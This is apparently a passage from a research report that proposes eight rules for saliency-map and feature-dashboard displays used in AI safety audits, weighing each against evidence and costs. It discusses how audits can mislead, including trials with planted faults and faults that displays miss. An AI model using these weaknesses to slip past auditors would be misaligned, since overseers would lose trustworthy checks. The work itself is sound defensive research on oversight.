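In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published four principles of explainable AI in 2021. A system should give reasons for its outputs, its users should be able to understand those reasons, the reasons should correctly reflect how the system works, and the system should operate only under the conditions its developers intended. The principles do not set rules for how to display the reasons visually. A technical specification on explainability from the international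 standards bodies ISO and IEC, TS 6254, describes methods for meeting the needs of different groups.

### Eight candidate rules

The table lists eight rules that safety audits could adopt. "Inferred" means that a rule, or part of it, follows from the calculations and experiments discussed earlier. Other researchers may have proposed it too.

| Rule | Origin |
|---|---|
| Shared scale with a legend in raw units | Crameri and colleagues propose the legend and Taylor and colleagues the real units; the shared scale is inferred |
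| Lightness-ordered colors with signs kept | Crameri and colleagues; Sundararajan and colleagues |
| Original image beside the overlay | Sundararajan and colleagues want both layers visible; the side-by-side layout is inferred |
| Control map from a randomized network | Leavitt and Morcos propose baselines; showing one in every audit is inferred |
| Examples from all activation levels | Leavitt and Morcos propose showing where examples lie in the full distribution; the sampling rule is inferred |
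| Logged settings and a second rendering | Inferred, with a precedent in clinical brain imaging |
| Judgment and confidence before and after viewing | Inferred |
| Trials on faulty and clean models | Leavitt and Morcos propose tests with people; the mix of models is inferred |

### A shared scale with a legend in raw units

With a shared scale, a color means the same thing in every image, so a network that weights all regions almost equally would no longer produce the same vivid map as one that relies on a single region. The closest evidence from human subjects is a study by Kaur and colleagues, in which data scientists misjudged inputs when charts had different axis ranges.

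Crameri and colleagues compare a figure without a color bar to a graph without axis labels. Taylor and colleagues add that the colors should show the size of an effect in real units, such as the percentage change in a brain signal, because a tiny effect can still be statistically strong.

The main drawback is that a few extreme scores can make everything else look faint. If one image in a batch has a maximum 20 times the usual one, an image with the usual maximum uses only 5 percent of the range, reaching about 13 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. Designers would then have to clip the scale, and they should list the limits and the share of pixels beyond them in the legend.

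Raw scores from different networks may also not be comparable. If a developer doubles every class score a network produces, each photograph keeps its label, but all the gradients and the apparent importance of every pixel double. A shared scale therefore makes most sense for images from the same network. To compare networks, designers could use scores that add up to a known total, as integrated gradients do, and show each pixel's share of it. These shares become unstable when positive and negative scores nearly cancel.

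### Lightness-ordered colors with signs kept

This rule lets people see which of two regions counted more, and whether each counted for or against the answer. Showing both positive and negative contributions requires a diverging colormap, with a neutral color at zero and steadily darker colors toward each end.

Software can easily get the zero point wrong. If scores run from −0.2 to 0.8 and the program stretches a blue-white-red colormap over that range, white falls at 0.3. A pixel with a score of 0.1 then looks blue, as if it were evidence against the class. To prevent this, the scale has to run from −0.8 to 0.8, but then most of the blue half goes unused, which leaves fewer shades for the scores that do occur. On a black-and-white printout, equally strong positive and negative scores look the same.

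The case that this rule would make auditors more accurate is weak. Rainbow colormaps performed best in some of the experiments with data maps. For saliency maps, Labarta and colleagues reported no difference in accuracy among three colormaps, though they did not compare them directly. The accessible colormap, Cividis, also did not help as expected, although 55 of the 78 participants with a visual impairment reported color blindness.

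Keeping the signs of scores is easier to defend than any particular set of colors, because readers can learn an unfamiliar colormap from a good legend but cannot recover signs that the designer has removed.

### The original image beside the overlay

Showing the untouched photograph next to the overlay lets the auditor check what lies under a highlight. A third panel with the map alone would preserve the order of lightness, which blending destroys. The layer separation principle proposed by Sundararajan and colleagues and the blending calculations both support this.

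On a screen 1,800 pixels wide, each of the three panels gets 600 pixels, which may be too few for small details in an X-ray. Auditors also have to match locations across panels, although a cursor that moves in all three at once would help. Letting auditors switch the overlay on and off would save space, but they would have to remember what they saw.

Looking back and forth could also tire auditors, since overlays took less mental effort than separate maps in Karran and colleagues' experiment. But overlays raised trust without good reason. The extra effort of using separate maps might be worthwhile if it makes auditors look more carefully, though nobody has tested whether it does.

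### A control map from a randomized network

A control map shows what the method draws when the network has learned nothing. To make one, the auditor replaces all the network's weights with random numbers and applies the method to the same photograph. If the photograph shows a bird and both maps trace its outline, the outline is no evidence that the trained network relies on the bird. Leavitt and Morcos recommend meaningful baselines of this kind, including edge detectors, and advise researchers to be more skeptical the more intuitive a picture feels.

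For most gradient methods, the control roughly doubles the computing time per image, which is manageable for an image classifier. A large language model would need a second copy with random weights. Feature dashboards could use a control that takes less computation, such as a list of top examples for a random direction. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that such lists looked as coherent as those for real neurons, so the comparison might show that a feature's examples are no more coherent than the control's.

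A control map from a network with random weights may have much smaller scores than the trained network's map. On a shared scale, the control could look blank, which would make the trained network's map seem specific even if both have the same shape. If the software normalizes the control separately, random noise could look like a strong result. The auditor should see the control on both scales, preferably for several sets of random weights.

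The best objection is Binder and colleagues' point that even a map of pure noise would pass the test. A control can therefore give an auditor reason to distrust a map, but a difference between the two maps does not show that the real one is faithful. Auditors who treat the difference as proof could become more overconfident than before.

### Examples sampled across all activation levels

A dashboard that shows only the examples that activate a feature most strongly can make an unreliable threat detector look perfect. Leavitt and Morcos recommend showing where examples fall in the full distribution of activations. Dugan and colleagues already do something similar by including weak and inactive examples when a language model labels features.

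A display could show five examples from each of four levels of activation. With so few examples, an auditor will almost certainly notice a bad label but could easily miss a mediocre one. If only half the texts at a level fit the feature's label, the chance that all five examples fit is 0.5⁵, or 3 percent. If 80 percent fit, the chance is 33 percent.

The main drawback is reading time. The DECODE trial had 16,384 features, and twenty examples for each would come to 327,680 examples, or about 455 hours of reading at five seconds per example. Auditors would have to limit the full display to features that matter for their conclusions and use automated checks for the rest.

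Mistakes about weak activations can matter even if each one barely affects the network, because there may be many of them. If a feature's effect is proportional to its activation, 1,000 passages at 5 percent of the maximum have more effect in total than 20 passages at the maximum. The display should therefore also show how common each activation level is, since showing five examples per level would otherwise make rare strong activations seem as frequent as weak ones.

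Even this rule does not reveal the threats that the feature missed entirely.

### Logged settings and a second rendering

Checking an audit requires redrawing its pictures. The audit log should therefore include the attribution method, random seeds, treatment of signs, normalization, clipping limits, smoothing, colormap, opacity and software versions. A written description is not enough because it can differ from the code, as Bordt and colleagues' did. Logging takes little effort because the software already has these values.

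The second rendering tests whether a conclusion depends on such settings. An auditor might compare a separately normalized map with one on a shared scale, or a thresholded map with a transparent one. If the suspicious highlight disappears, the conclusion needs other evidence. Taylor and colleagues describe a similar trend in clinical brain imaging, where practitioners look at results at several thresholds. They also insist that readers should see the fuller results, because outsiders can't evaluate checks that a research group only says it made.

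This rule also creates a new way for auditors to mislead themselves. Nine choices with two options each allow 512 renderings of the same scores, and an auditor who tries enough of them may find one that supports almost any conclusion. The team should therefore choose the second rendering before seeing the first and report both.

Auditors can also easily overrate agreement between the renderings, because both use the same scores. If Grad-CAM highlights a region that the network cannot use, both renderings will show it. A second attribution method or a test on an altered image would be better evidence, but would take more work.

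### Judgment and confidence before and after viewing

Here the auditor records a conclusion and a confidence level after seeing the input and the network's answer, and again after seeing the explanation. Comparing the two records shows whether the explanation changed the conclusion or only made the auditor more confident. Repeated ratings revealed the second effect in Cohen and colleagues' puzzle experiment. Recording an opinion first might also have kept students in the shopping-assistant study from adopting the AI detector's verdicts so readily.

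The recording takes perhaps half a minute per case and could make people defend their first answer. A more fundamental problem is that nobody knows the truth in a real audit, so a rise in confidence could be justified.

A rule of probability partly solves this. For someone who reasons consistently, the average confidence expected after seeing evidence equals the confidence before it:

P(sound) = Σ P(map) · P(sound | map).

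Suppose an auditor starts each of 100 reviews 60 percent confident that the network is sound. If the maps raise this to 80 percent in half the reviews, they should lower it to an average of 40 percent in the other half. If confidence rises in nearly all 100, the auditor may be finding the maps reassuring regardless of what they show. But the initial 60 percent may have been too low, so the pattern is a reason to test the display but doesn't prove that it misleads.

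This check needs many records from comparable reviews. A team that audits only three networks a year could still use the rule to find individual cases where an auditor's confidence jumped but the auditor cannot name anything in the display that justified it.

### Trials of the display on faulty and clean models

Before relying on a display, an organization could test it on people who do not know which models contain a planted fault. Leavitt and Morcos urge researchers to verify that explanations actually inform people. The test should include clean models, because otherwise a display that makes everyone suspicious would look excellent. With ten faulty and ten clean models, an auditor who rejects all 20 finds every fault but also wrongly rejects the ten clean models.

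This rule has the most direct support, because tests with planted faults have exposed problems that opinions and trust ratings missed. Clinicians kept following biased networks even when heatmaps made the bias obvious, and showing people training images made them equally doubtful of sound and faulty classifiers. A trial would also measure how accurate an auditor's confidence is, which can't be determined from the before-and-after records alone.

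Testing displays in trials is expensive, however. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an improvement from 50 to 70 percent of faults found, a trial needs about 90 judgments of faulty models for each display, and more if the same person makes several of them. Judgments of clean models are additional. Most of the interface trials with human auditors were much smaller than this. A small organization would probably need to share displays and trial results with others.

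The most important objection is that researchers tend to plant faults their tools can show, such as a network's reliance on a printed caption or on a cactus behind every woodpecker. A display that makes those faults easy to find might not help auditors find one that has no location in the image, such as reliance on lighting, or a behavior that a language model shows only after a long conversation. Trials should therefore include faults chosen by people who did not design the display, and some that its designers expect it to miss.
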